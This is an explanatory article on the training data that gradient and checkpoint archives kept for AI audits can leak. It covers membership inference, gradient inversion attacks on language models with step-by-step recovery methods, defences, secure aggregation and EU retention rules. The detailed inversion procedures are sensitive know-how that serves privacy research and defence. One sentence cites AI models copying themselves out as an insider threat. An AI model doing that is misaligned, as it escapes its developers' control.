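# Training records kept for AI audits and the data they can leak

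## Training records, their use in audits, and how leakage is measured

Training an AI model means making many small adjustments to its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The training software also computes many other numbers, such as the size of the model's error on each example, how each example would change the weights, and the values that pass through the model's inner layers. Most of these exist for only a fraction of a second, but a developer can save them. A training record is anything that the software computes during training and the developer stores.

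An AI audit checks a system, or the way a company built it, against criteria set in advance. Auditors have good reason to want training records, because a finished model is poor evidence of how it was built. But the software computes these records from the training data, and a reader can reconstruct the original text, images or biological sequences from some of them. A developer who deletes a hospital's patient notes after training but keeps the gradients may still hold the notes in another form. How much a reader can recover depends on the kind of record, what else the archive contains and who the reader is.

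### One training step

Training runs in steps. At the start of each step, the software draws a small set of examples, called a batch, from the training data. The simplest record a step can leave is a list of the examples in its batch. The model then processes every example in the batch, which is called the forward pass. Each layer turns the vector it receives into a new one, and these intermediate vectors are called activations, or hidden states. A loss function then compares the last layer's output with the correct answer and gives a single number, the loss, which is large when the output is far from correct. An example's losses over the course of training are called its loss trace.

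Next the software works backwards through the layers to find how the loss would respond to a change in each weight. For one example the result is a per-example gradient, a vector with one entry for every weight in the model. The sum or average over the batch is the batch gradient, and the optimizer, the rule that updates the weights, uses it to lower the loss a little. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, write the update as

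θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ − η · Σ ∇ℓ(f(x), y)

where θᵢ stands for the weights at step i, x for an example, y for its correct answer, f(x) for the model's output, ℓ for the loss and ∇ℓ for its gradient. The sum Σ runs over the batch, and η is the learning rate, a small constant. From time to time the developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, often together with the optimizer's own running totals.

A model with a single weight w illustrates the arithmetic. It predicts w · x, and its loss is the squared error. Training starts from w = 1 with a learning rate of 0.01. The batch contains two examples, x = 3 with correct answer 6 and x = 2 with correct answer 1.

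| Stage | Record | Value in the toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing the batch | Batch list | examples 1 and 2 |
| Forward pass | Activations | none, since there are no inner layers |
| Comparison with the answer | Losses | 9 and 1 |
| Backward pass | Per-example gradients | −18 and 4 |
| Summing | Batch gradient | −14 |
| Update and save | Checkpoint | w = 1.14 |

In a real model with a billion weights, the gradient for a single example at a single step has a billion entries, or about two gigabytes at two bytes each. Ordinary training code needs only the batch gradient and never forms these per-example gradients separately, so an archive of them exists only if someone decided to build one.

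Everyday logs contain much less detail. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) studied 85 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used software libraries for privacy, fairness and similar aims. Privacy accounted for 89.3% of the 5,733 library calls they examined. Yet the projects' logs did not usually include epsilon and delta, the two numbers that set the strength of a differential-privacy guarantee, which limits how much any one person's data can affect what a system releases.

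### What auditors want to know

An auditor may not need training records. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model's architecture and the trained model. They conclude that every auditor should have at least black-box access, which means being able to submit inputs to the finished model and see its outputs, but that access to the whole training pipeline is often unnecessary. They point out that stronger access brings the auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system. They also concede that black-box tests miss some things, chiefly the developer's process and intentions. Training records could help auditors examine these.

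An auditor may ask whether the developer followed the procedure it declared. Cen and Alur recall that around 2017 an objective function in Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which amplified emotional content. Facebook noticed this only in 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Reviewing the written procedure might have caught the problem, but it could not have shown that the deployed model came from that procedure, since the same data and procedure can yield many different models. To check this, the auditor needs checkpoints, batch lists and logged losses, and can then try a replay, which means re-running a stretch of training to see whether it gives the recorded result.

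Auditors may also want to know which training data caused a behaviour. If a model gives instructions it should refuse, an auditor can compute the gradient for that output and look for training examples whose gradients point in a similar direction. This requires either per-example gradients, usually compressed, or stored activations.

Auditors may also need to check whether a model was trained on forbidden data, such as unlicensed books, patient records used without consent, or the genomes of dangerous viruses. A complete and accurate batch list would show whether it was. If auditors cannot trust the list, they have to rely on membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given example was in the training set. *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients* (2026) presents one such test, GradAudit, which uses gradients and needs access to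 the model's internals. The paper acknowledges that others could adapt related techniques to extract sensitive information from training data.

*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) demonstrates that a naive audit using such tests can substantially overestimate leakage when the suspected examples differ in kind from the comparison examples. If all the suspected articles date from 2024 and all the comparison articles from 2026, a test may detect the difference in date and report it as membership. A developer can also measure exposure during training. *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness* (2025) proposes a score for how much the run discloses about each example, without changing the training algorithm.

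### Grades of leakage

The least a record can leak about an example is membership, meaning that the example was in the training set. Even this may be serious. *SoK*, a survey of privacy attacks on machine learning by Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), gives the case of a model trained on the clinical records of patients with an infectious disease, where membership amounts to a diagnosis. In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a record and infers a missing field, such as a genotype. Property inference, a related attack, infers a trait that the data do not state. In *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning*, Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues (2024) removed the sex column from a census dataset and computed gradients on single-sex batches. An attacker with only 100 sample records for practice could still infer the sex from the gradients, scoring 0.92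 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Reconstruction goes further and recovers content. It may be partial, recovering a name or half a sentence, or exact, recovering the whole example. Each grade of attack needs its own test, because a record that is safe against one attack is not always safe against more ambitious ones. Salem and colleagues proved that security against one attack implies security against the other for some pairs of attacks. For other pairs, they constructed systems that are secure against one attack and completely insecure against the other.

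The usual measure of membership leakage is an attack's true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The attack scores every candidate document and flags those above a threshold. If it is tested on 1,000 documents from the training set and 1,000 from outside it, and flags 50 from the training set and one from outside, its true-positive rate is 5% and its false-positive rate is 0.1%. It classifies only 52% of the 2,000 documents correctly, barely better than random guessing, but 50 of the 51 it flags were in the training set, so it has revealed the membership of those 50.

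Carlini and colleagues argued for this measure because average accuracy hides such cases and makes weak attacks look stronger than they are. They tested a simple attack that treats a low loss as a sign of membership. It reached 60% accuracy on an image classifier, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it identified no members. Among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, it was right only 48% of the time. The measure has since become a convention, and *LeakBoost* (2026) still follows it. An auditor should also consider the number of outside documents. If there are a million instead of a thousand, the same 0.1% rate produces 1,000 false accusations alongside the 50 true ones.

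Measuring the success of an attribute attack requires a baseline. If 90% of patients are non-smokers, an attacker who always guesses "non-smoker" is right 90% of the time without reading anything. Salem and colleagues therefore recommend using the advantage, which is the attack's gain in accuracy over the baseline divided by the largest possible gain. In this example, an attack that is right 95% of the time has an advantage of (0.95 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90), or 0.5.

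Researchers often compare recovered text with the original using ROUGE, a family of scores originally designed to grade automatic summaries. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

| Recovered text | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
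|---|---|---|---|
| hepatitis for positive tested Berg Anna | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Anna Berg tested negative for hepatitis | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

The scrambled version reveals the secret to any reader, even though two of its three scores are poor. The fluent version scores well on all three but gets the diagnosis wrong. ROUGE is a fair guide to how much wording an attack recovers, but a poor guide to whether that wording includes the sensitive part.

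### Who might read the archive

In the keynote *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot (2018) remarked that adversaries would obviously target the logs that developers collect for audits. Papernot worried that an attacker might alter the log to cover a trail, so the log must be tamperproof. Leakage is a separate problem that tamperproofing does not solve, because an attacker may still be able to copy a log that nobody can alter.

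The most familiar threat to training records is an outside thief. The code of practice that accompanies the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, describes a non-state attacker with the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals, several months, up to a million euros and no prior access to the company. Such a group might obtain only the contents of one server. Insiders start from a better position because they may know the training code, the data sources and the layout of the archive. The code's definition of insider threats covers disgruntled employees, industrial spies, AI models that copy themselves out, and accidental leaks.

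Auditors also read training records, and they do so lawfully. Cen and Alur distinguish internal auditors, external auditors whom the company hires, and third parties such as regulators or journalists. An auditor with full access may have more material than any thief: the records, the code, the checkpoints and a list of documents to test for. Keeping a copy in the auditor's office also adds another place from which the material could be stolen.

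How much these readers can learn from a record depends heavily on what else they hold, especially the matching checkpoint, because a gradient depends on both the example and the weights at that step. In the toy model, a reader who has only the per-example gradient of −18 can infer almost nothing about the example, because infinitely many examples produce that gradient. If the reader also has the loss of 9, x must be 3 or −3. With the checkpoint from before the step, w = 1, the reader can also work out that the correct answer is 6 or −6, respectively. Attacks on real models seldom solve equations this neatly, but most need the weights for the same reason. The attackers whom Li and colleagues study compute gradients for sample data at the current weights, train a classifier on them, and then apply it to the private gradient. An audit archive often includes the checkpoint, since the auditor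 needs it alongside the record to verify anything.

### Evidence from federated learning

Most of the evidence on leaking gradients comes from federated learning, in which many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train one model together. Each client computes an update on its own data and sends only the update to a server. Li and colleagues assume a passive attacker, a server that follows the protocol and only looks at what it receives. Someone who reads an audit archive is in much the same position, so the results carry over, though not in every respect. An archive is safer in one respect, because it leaks only if the wrong person gets in, whereas a federated server routinely receives the updates. Li and colleagues also note that attacks which reconstruct data from gradients rest on strong assumptions and do not extend to large batches.

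The archive is also riskier because it can contain every round of training, whereas a federated attacker may see only a few. Li and colleagues found that attacks become more accurate as they combine gradients from several rounds. A developer can fix a live system when a better attack appears, but cannot fix a copy of the archive that somebody has already taken, so it stays exposed to later attacks. The attack that Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2021 found ten times as many members at low false-positive rates as earlier attacks had, and it would have worked just as well on models from years before.

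### What European law requires developers to keep

The AI Act contains several duties to keep documents, but none of them mentions gradients or activations. For general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. Developers must describe the training process and the main design choices, the type and provenance of the data, the number of data points and the computing power used. The list requires only descriptions and does not include checkpoints.

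The Act sets heavier duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or policing. The European Commission's *Annex IV* adds datasheets on the training data, test logs and signed test reports. The AI Act's *Article 12* requires automatic logs, but these cover events in the system's operation. Its rules for remote biometric identification come closest to preserving raw data, because the log must include the input that led to a match. The AI Act's *Article 18* sets a retention period of ten years after the system reaches the market. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed these duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

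The code of practice, which developers of general-purpose models may sign to help demonstrate compliance, follows the same pattern. Its safety chapter requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards, again for ten years. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) allows the AI Office, which oversees these models for the Commission, to request any additional information it needs for its tasks. That wording seems broad enough to cover a gradient log if a developer has one, but it doesn't require developers to make one.

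A developer who archives gradients for ten years alongside the paperwork therefore does more than these provisions require. If the gradients derive from personal data, the developer also risks storing such data longer than necessary, which *Privacy in the Age of AI* (2025), a taxonomy of data risks, lists as a data retention failure that increases exposure to a breach.

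## Gradients of single examples and small batches

How much a weight should change depends on the value that passed through it, so the training software multiplies that value into the gradient. This is why gradients leak training data. For a single example, an attacker can sometimes recover the value with one division. A batch's gradient combines values from many examples, and most research on gradient inversion, the recovery of training data from gradients, is about separating them.

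### Recovering an input by division

Most of a neural network's weights sit in linear layers. A linear layer multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b, which gives the output z = Wx + b. In the backward pass, the software works out the output error δ, which measures how the loss L would respond to a change in each entry of z. The chain rule of calculus then gives both gradients:

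∂L/∂W = δ xᵀ  and  ∂L/∂b = δ

Each row of the weight gradient is therefore the whole input vector multiplied by one entry of the error. Suppose a layer has three inputs and two outputs, the input is (2, −1, 3), and the error is (0.5, −0.2).

| | Weight gradient | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|
| First output | (1, −0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 |
| Second output | (−0.4, 0.2, −0.6) | −0.2 |

Dividing the first row by 0.5 or the second row by −0.2 gives (2, −1, 3). The attacker can read both divisors from the bias gradient and needs neither the weights nor the correct answer. *SSGD* (2020), a paper on safer gradient descent, credits Phong and colleagues with this observation, which they made for a single neuron. If the layer has no bias, as in many recent language models, the attacker learns the input's direction but not its length.

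In an image classifier whose first layer is linear, x is the image itself. In a language model, x is a vector that represents a token (a word or part of a word), and the attacker needs the model's table of token vectors to identify the token.

The division no longer recovers an input when the gradients of two examples are summed. If the second example has input (1, 4, 0) and error (0.3, 0.6), the rows of the summed weight gradient are (1.3, 0.7, 1.5) and (0.2, 2.6, −0.6), and the first entry of the summed bias gradient is 0.8. Dividing the first row by 0.8 gives (1.625, 0.875, 1.875), which matches neither input.

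The two rows are still informative, because the sums of their multiples form a plane that contains both inputs. A point (a, b, c) is on this plane if −4a + b + 3c = 0, so an attacker with a list of possible inputs can test each one. Both true inputs give 0, while a decoy such as (1, 1, 2) gives 3 and can be ruled out. The most accurate attacks on language models use this test in thousands of dimensions.

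### From matching gradients to testing tokens

*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) introduced the first widely known attack, now called gradient matching. The attacker starts with random data, computes its gradient at the same weights as the recorded gradient, and measures the distance between the two. The attacker then adjusts the data slightly to shrink that distance, and repeats the process many times. Zhu and colleagues reported recovering pixel-accurate images and matching text tokens, at a time when many people thought gradients were safe to share.

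The method often failed to converge and did not reliably find the correct labels. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) proved in *iDLG* that a single example's gradient still reveals its label when the classifier is trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss. The output error is negative only at the correct class, so its sign identifies the label before any search begins.

When gradient matching failed, it was unclear whether the gradient lacked the information or the search had missed it. To address this, Wang, Lee and Lei (2023), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably*, compared the number of unknowns with the number of equations. A batch of B examples, each with d input numbers and a label, has B(d + 1) unknowns, and the gradient gives one equation per weight. Eight small colour images of 3,072 numbers each, with their labels, have 24,584 unknowns, far fewer than the million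 equations from a model with a million weights.

Having enough equations is necessary but does not guarantee a unique answer. Wang and colleagues proved that a single gradient at random weights does identify the batch for a broad class of fully connected networks, provided they are wide enough. Because the result holds at random weights, the leak does not depend on the model memorising its data, and a gradient from the first step of a run can reveal as much as one from the last. Wang and colleagues also note that the matching problem is computationally intractable in general, even for one example, so a failed search does not show that a gradient is safe.

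Text is harder to recover than images because tokens are discrete. An attacker can adjust a pixel's brightness gradually but can't turn one word into another by small steps. Gradient matching also tends to find the right words in the wrong order. Balunovic, Dimitrov and colleagues addressed this in *LAMP* (2022) by alternating the usual adjustments with rearrangements of the tokens. They scored each rearrangement partly by how probable it was under GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. In *DAGER* (2024), Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues replaced the search with a test of individual tokens and often recovered text exactly.

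### How the subspace test works

A transformer, the standard design for language models, turns every token into a vector. The number of entries in this vector is the model's hidden width, d. In each layer, the model multiplies these vectors by several matrices, one of which is the query matrix W_Q. If the batch contains T tokens in total, their vectors form a table Z with T rows and d columns, and the gradient of the query matrix is

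∂L/∂W_Q = Zᵀ · ∂L/∂Q

where Q = Z · W_Q is the layer's query output. This is the linear-layer formula again, summed over all the tokens. Even a single example therefore produces a mixture, because it contains many tokens. (The matrices are laid out the other way round here, so columns take the place of rows.)

The attack depends on the gradient having low rank. Its rank is at most T, because each token contributes at most one independent direction. If T is smaller than d and the errors ∂L/∂Q are linearly independent, the columns of the gradient span the same space as the token vectors. This space contains every true token and almost certainly excludes a wrong one.

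For a decoder, the type of model behind chatbots, the attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker takes the recorded query gradient of the first layer and computes a set of perpendicular directions that span it, dropping any that are too weak to distinguish from rounding error.
2. For every token in the vocabulary, the attacker computes the vector that would enter the first layer and measures its distance from the span. Tokens within a small tolerance stay on the list.
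3. The attacker now knows roughly which tokens occurred, but not in what order. To find the order, the attacker runs candidate openings through the first layer and tests the resulting vectors against the query gradient of the second layer.
4. A decoder reads from left to right, so the vector at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. The attacker can therefore extend a correct opening one token at a time.

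Step 3 needs the weights, which is why the matching checkpoint matters so much.

Encoders, which developers use for search and classification, are harder to attack because every position depends on the whole text. DAGER's procedure for encoders finds the texts' lengths from their end-of-text tokens, then forms combinations of the surviving tokens and tests each combination as a whole. This soon becomes impossible in models whose first-layer inputs contain no information about position. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) counts about 1.3 × 10³⁵ possible arrangements for two texts of 16 tokens each.

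### Why one example leaks more than a batch

The rank condition shows how much batch size matters. The table below applies it to a model with a hidden width of 4,096 and training sequences of 512 tokens. The last column gives the typical distance from the span, √(1 − T/d), for a wrong token whose vector has length 1 and points in a random direction.

| Sequences in the gradient | Tokens | Directions left over | Typical distance of a wrong token |
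|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 3,584 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 0.71 |
| 7 | 3,584 | 512 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 4,096 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 524,288 | 0 | 0 |

A wrong token is easy to spot when the gradient comes from one sequence, but with eight sequences the span can fill the entire space, so every token in the vocabulary passes the test. A large language model's training batch can contain far more than eight sequences, so this attack recovers nothing from the batch gradient. Other attacks, such as SOMP, target summed updates directly.

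Storing per-example gradients removes the protection that large batches provide. If a developer trains on batches of 1,024 sequences but stores each sequence's gradient separately, an attacker can reconstruct the sequences one at a time, which is far easier than recovering them all from a single combined gradient. Logging gradients partway through a training step can have the same effect. Training clusters split a batch across many processors, and each processor may handle only a few sequences at a time, so gradients logged before the processors combine their results are small-batch gradients.

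In this model, a single example of 8,192 tokens is long enough to break the rank condition, which rules out the subspace test. Gradient matching does not depend on this condition, so it is not ruled out.

### Attacks on noisy and rounded gradients

DAGER accepts or rejects each token at a fixed tolerance, so a small disturbance to the gradient can make it reject every true token. Kalikman and colleagues designed TIGER to work on gradients with a little added noise or fewer stored digits, changes that had seemed enough to protect a developer's archive.

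TIGER measures the same distance from the span but never uses it to make a yes-or-no decision. The attacker starts with a random vector in place of the unknown token, runs it through the model, and computes

ℓ = Σ ‖u − Pu‖²

The sum runs over the layers under attack. In each layer, u is the resulting vector scaled to length 1, and Pu is the nearest point to u in that layer's span. Without this scaling, the search could reduce the distance by shrinking the vector toward zero. The attacker adjusts the starting vector to reduce ℓ, then looks up the vocabulary token that points in the most similar direction. Because the attack adds up evidence from several layers, it can tolerate errors that would make a test on a single layer fail.

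Kalikman and colleagues ran the attack on one graphics processor, using the first 15 layers, 500 random starts and 3,000 adjustments per start. Using more than about 10 to 15 layers did not improve accuracy. An archive holding the weights and the query gradients of only those early layers would therefore be enough to run the attack.

For decoders, the attack again works from left to right. A mistake in the first token usually ruins the rest of the sequence, and when a batch contains several sequences, the search tends to find the same first token repeatedly, so the attack penalizes first tokens it has already found. For encoders, the attack has to adjust all the tokens together, and several reconstructions can collapse into copies of one text. To avoid this, it adds a term requiring the recovered vectors to cover the whole span. Without this term, the share of words recovered fell from 72.2%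 to 41.4%.

The attacker in these experiments is passive and knows the model's design, its current weights, the batch size and the length of each sequence. The attacker sees the gradients of every layer except the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. The attacker does not need the labels. Anyone with an audit archive that includes checkpoints and batch lists would probably know as much.

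The decoder was Gemma-3-4B-IT, Google's open-weight model with about four billion weights, and the encoder was EmbeddingGemma-300M. The private texts were passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Kalikman and colleagues ran ten batches in each setting. In the noise experiments, they used 16-token sequences and added an independent random number with standard deviation σ to every entry of the gradient. The table gives ROUGE-1, the overlap in individual tokens, as a percentage for the decoder.

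| Sequences in the batch | Attack | No noise | σ = 0.00001 | σ = 0.0001 | σ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DAGER | 93.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | TIGER | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 2 | TIGER | 98.9 | 89.8 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| 4 | TIGER | 99.1 | 92.9 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 8 | DAGER | 85.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 8 | TIGER | 92.2 | 83.9 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

DAGER fails at the smallest noise level. With a batch of one, TIGER recovers more than 70% of the tokens at noise levels up to σ = 0.001, but with eight sequences it recovers less than a fifth at that level. An archive of per-example gradients corresponds to the batch of one, which is the worst case for privacy.

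A second experiment varied the number of passages while keeping the total at 128 tokens. At σ = 0.00005, the attack recovered 91.2% of the tokens when they all came from one passage and 39.7% when they came from eight passages of 16 tokens each. Kalikman and colleagues suggest that the attack benefits from the tokens it has already recovered in a sequence, and that a long passage provides more of them.

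Rounding gave even less protection than noise. Training software commonly stores numbers in BF16, a two-byte format that keeps only two or three significant digits. When Kalikman and colleagues rounded the gradients to BF16, TIGER's score fell only from 99.1% to 94.5% on the decoder and from 72.2% to 65.5% on the encoder, while DAGER's fell to zero. Storing an archive in this format halves its size but does not make it noticeably safer.

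Encoders were more sensitive to noise. Without noise, TIGER recovered 90.8% of the tokens from one short text and 60.3% from a batch of sixteen, compared with 9.8% and 23.3% for LAMP. With noise at σ = 0.00001, TIGER's scores dropped to 48.1% and 22.3%. Even without noise, TIGER recovered words better than their order. For a single text of 256 tokens, it scored 64.5% on ROUGE-1 but only 26.5% on ROUGE-L, which accounts for word order.

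A developer could perhaps add enough noise to stop the attack without losing much accuracy. When Kalikman and colleagues trained Gemma on a set of invented facts while adding noise, its accuracy barely changed until σ passed 0.01, ten times the strongest noise they tested against the attack. However, adding noise of a fixed size does not provide a formal differential-privacy guarantee, and a better attack could overcome it. The decoder experiments also used sequences of at most 128 tokens, whereas a medical record or a book chapter can run to thousands.

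### Dropout, frozen layers and pruning

In many early experiments, researchers made the attack easier than it would be in practice. They switched off dropout, a common technique that ignores a random selection of neurons at each training step, and they trained the embedding layer, which leaks tokens directly. In *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, Feng, Chegne and colleagues (2024) kept dropout on and froze the embedding layer. They used a gradient-matching attack called GRAB on BERT, an older encoder from Google, while it was being trained to classify short sentences.

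GRAB estimates both the text and which neurons were ignored. It then reorders the tokens with a search that keeps the few best arrangements at each position. On the standard version of BERT, with one sentence per gradient, GRAB recovered 87.7% of the words, compared with 75.9% for the better version of LAMP. For the sentence "was the child running to the car?", the attack returned "was running to the car the child?".

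Estimating the ignored neurons mattered most in larger models. On RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT with 355 million weights, GRAB recovered 74.1% of the words with this step and 7.1% without it. An audit archive might make this step unnecessary for an attacker. To replay a stretch of training exactly, an auditor must reproduce the same random choices, so the archive needs to contain the random seed, and the seed determines which neurons the software ignored.

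Feng and colleagues also tested GRAB on large batches, where its ROUGE-1 score fell to 54.9% with 32 sentences and 39.7% with 128. The second figure probably overstates the leak, because they compared each original sentence with every recovered sentence and kept the best match. With 128 short sentences, common words will produce some overlap by chance. ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of neighbouring words, was only 13.6%. Still, accuracy declines gradually under gradient matching, without the sharp cut-off of the subspace test.

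Pruning, which sets part of the gradient to zero, failed against GRAB, although Zhu and colleagues had recommended it as the most effective defence that leaves the training settings unchanged. With 99% of the entries removed, GRAB still recovered 85.9% of the words, because an attacker can see which entries are zero and ignore the same ones when comparing gradients. LAMP, an older attack, recovered nothing under the same conditions, so a developer who had tested only LAMP would have concluded that pruning worked. Pruning also lowered the model's score from 0.77 to 0.45, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

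### Training on substituted words

If altering the gradient does not hide the text, a developer can alter the text before computing the gradient. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GHOST, which replaces every token with one that has a different meaning but a similar vector inside the model.

GHOST first lists each token's nearest neighbours, normally 70. It discards neighbours that are likely to mean the same thing as the token, such as other forms of the same word or tokens whose own lists include it. It then chooses replacements from the rest to keep the model's internal vectors for the new sentence as close as possible to those for the original. In one example, a sentence about a compromise that ends six months of stalled negotiations became "Becauseromising bizarre concluded THREE kilometers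 had discouraged tensions."

GHOST lowered the DAGER attack's ROUGE-1 score from between 87% and 100% to between 2% and 8% across GPT-2 and three Llama models from Meta. Feng and colleagues also tested five strategies for reversing the defence, assuming an attacker who recovers the substituted text perfectly and knows exactly how the method works. The best strategy reached 29%.

The drop in model quality varied widely. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

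| Model and task | Measure | Original text | Substituted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, film reviews | Accuracy | 92% | 82% |
| BERT-base, mood of tweets | Accuracy | 76% | 63% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, film reviews | Accuracy | 94% | 92% |
| Llama-3-8B, company emails | Perplexity | 6.45 | 11.03 |
| Llama-2-13B, news | Perplexity | 3.30 | 58.65 |

Losing two points of accuracy may be acceptable. Training on the substituted news lowered Llama-2-13B's perplexity from about 28,200, so the model still learned a good deal, but its final perplexity was almost 18 times as high as with the original text. The method also has to be in place before training starts, so it cannot protect an existing archive.

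GHOST also makes auditing harder, because the stored gradients describe the substituted text. An auditor who traces a harmful answer back to its source will find a string of odd words, and will need a list that links each substitute to its original to interpret them. That list is as sensitive as the training data. An attacker who suspects that a particular document was in the training set could also run GHOST on it and see whether the result resembles the recovered text. GHOST also needs a vocabulary large enough to offer neighbours with different meanings. A model that reads DNA one letter at a time has only four main tokens, so GHOST would have almost nothing to substitute.

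### Whether an attacker can check a guess

Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* that researchers overstate these dangers. The paper is mainly about what people can learn from a finished model, but it also makes two points about gradient inversion.

The attack requires access to gradients, so it doesn't work against a company that trains a model on its own computers and keeps no gradients. In practice, this limits the attack to federated and other decentralised learning. An audit archive removes this limit because it preserves the gradients that central training would otherwise discard.

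The other objection is that attackers cannot tell whether they have succeeded. Experimenters can check a reconstruction against the original, but a real attacker does not have the original. Domingo-Ferrer writes that there is "no numerical decision criterion", and that a meaningful image is not necessarily one from the training set. This is a serious objection to attacks on finished models, because a fluent patient note might be real or the model might have made it up.

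Someone who holds a gradient and its matching checkpoint can test a guess at the text by computing the guess's gradient at the same weights and comparing it with the recorded one. In the toy model from the previous section, a match proves little because many different examples share a gradient when there is only one weight. With a billion weights, a wrong guess would have to match a billion numbers at once. For the networks it covers, the theorem of Wang and colleagues rules out a different batch with the same gradient.

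The ability to check guesses also weakens another of Domingo-Ferrer's arguments, that finding a record by trying every possibility is as hard as cracking a cryptographic key of the same information content. Such a search is infeasible beyond about 64 bits. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁶⁰ possible texts of 512 tokens, far too many to try. But an attacker who can check one position at a time, as DAGER does with decoders, needs at most about 51 million tests (512 × 100,000).

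Feng and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that GRAB has limitations in checking whether recovered text was in the training data, although they also say that an attacker can infer a match from a small distance between gradients. If the attacker does not know which neurons dropout ignored, even the correct text will not reproduce the gradient exactly. Differences in hardware and rounding have a similar effect. If the gradient comes from a large batch, the attacker has to guess every example in it correctly before the two gradients match.

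Noise that makes it hard to find a text from its gradient can still leave it easy to confirm a correct guess. Suppose the true text's gradient has length 1 and the developer added noise with σ = 0.001 to every entry. The attacker can measure how far the recorded gradient extends in the direction of the guess's gradient. For a correct guess, the result is 1, give or take about 0.001, no matter how many weights the model has. A wrong guess gives a smaller value unless its gradient points the same way. For this reason, formal differential privacy sets the noise in proportion to the largest gradient that an example may contribute.

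To check that a developer's batch list is accurate, an auditor can recompute a listed document's gradient from the checkpoint and compare it with the record. Attackers can use the same comparison to verify a guess about the training data, so making it impossible would also stop auditors from verifying the list this way.

Domingo-Ferrer also cites a 2023 review by Ovi and Gangopadhyay, which concluded that some defences against gradient inversion work with only a slight loss of accuracy. The defences it examined included lower-precision numbers, pruning and differential privacy. TIGER has since recovered text from rounded gradients and GRAB from pruned ones, so developers can no longer rely on that conclusion for lower precision or pruning.

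A developer might store the gradients and checkpoints separately, so that a thief who takes only the gradients cannot use them to check guesses about the training data. This works best for a model trained from scratch with secret starting weights. If the developer started from a public model, the attacker can download the first checkpoint. With a complete log of batch gradients and the optimizer's settings, the attacker can then apply the update rule step by step to rebuild every later checkpoint.

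## Secure aggregation: keeping only summed gradients

The subspace test fails once a gradient sums over more tokens than the model's hidden width, so a developer can make an archive safer by keeping only sums over large batches. A developer who holds all the data needs no special technique to do this. If several organisations hold the data and do not want to show their updates to each other or to a server, they can use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals the sum of the updates but no individual update.

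### How the masks cancel

Suppose hospitals A, B and C hold the numbers 4, −1 and 3, and a server should learn only the sum, 6. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One hospital adds the mask to its number and the other subtracts it. Here A and B share the mask 10, A and C share −7, and B and C share 5.

| Hospital | Own number | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | + 10 + (−7) | 7 |
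| B | −1 | − 10 + 5 | −6 |
| C | 3 | − (−7) − 5 | 5 |

The server adds 7, −6 and 5 and gets 6, because every mask appears once with each sign.

Masks this small would still reveal each number's approximate size. The real protocol avoids this by letting numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock, and by drawing masks evenly from the whole range. A masked number is then equally likely to be any value in that range. With a limit of 100, −6 becomes 94, and 7 + 94 + 5 = 106 wraps around to 6. Clients must first round their gradients to whole numbers. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), which applies the protocol to recordings of brain activity, uses a limit of 2³².

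*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes the protocol, which was designed for phones, where data traffic is expensive. Two phones agree on a short secret seed and each expands it into the same long mask, so they don't have to exchange a mask with millions of entries. With 1,024 phones and updates of about a million numbers, the protocol needed 1.73 times the traffic of sending the updates unprotected.

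### Dropouts and trust

If hospital C agrees on its masks and then loses its connection, the server receives only 7 and −6. These add up to 1 instead of the correct 3 because the masks A and B share with C, −7 and 5, have not cancelled. To prepare for this, each client beforehand splits the secret key behind its masks into shares and gives one to every other client. Any t shares can rebuild the key, and fewer reveal nothing about it. The server collects t shares of C's key, recomputes the two masks and removes them.

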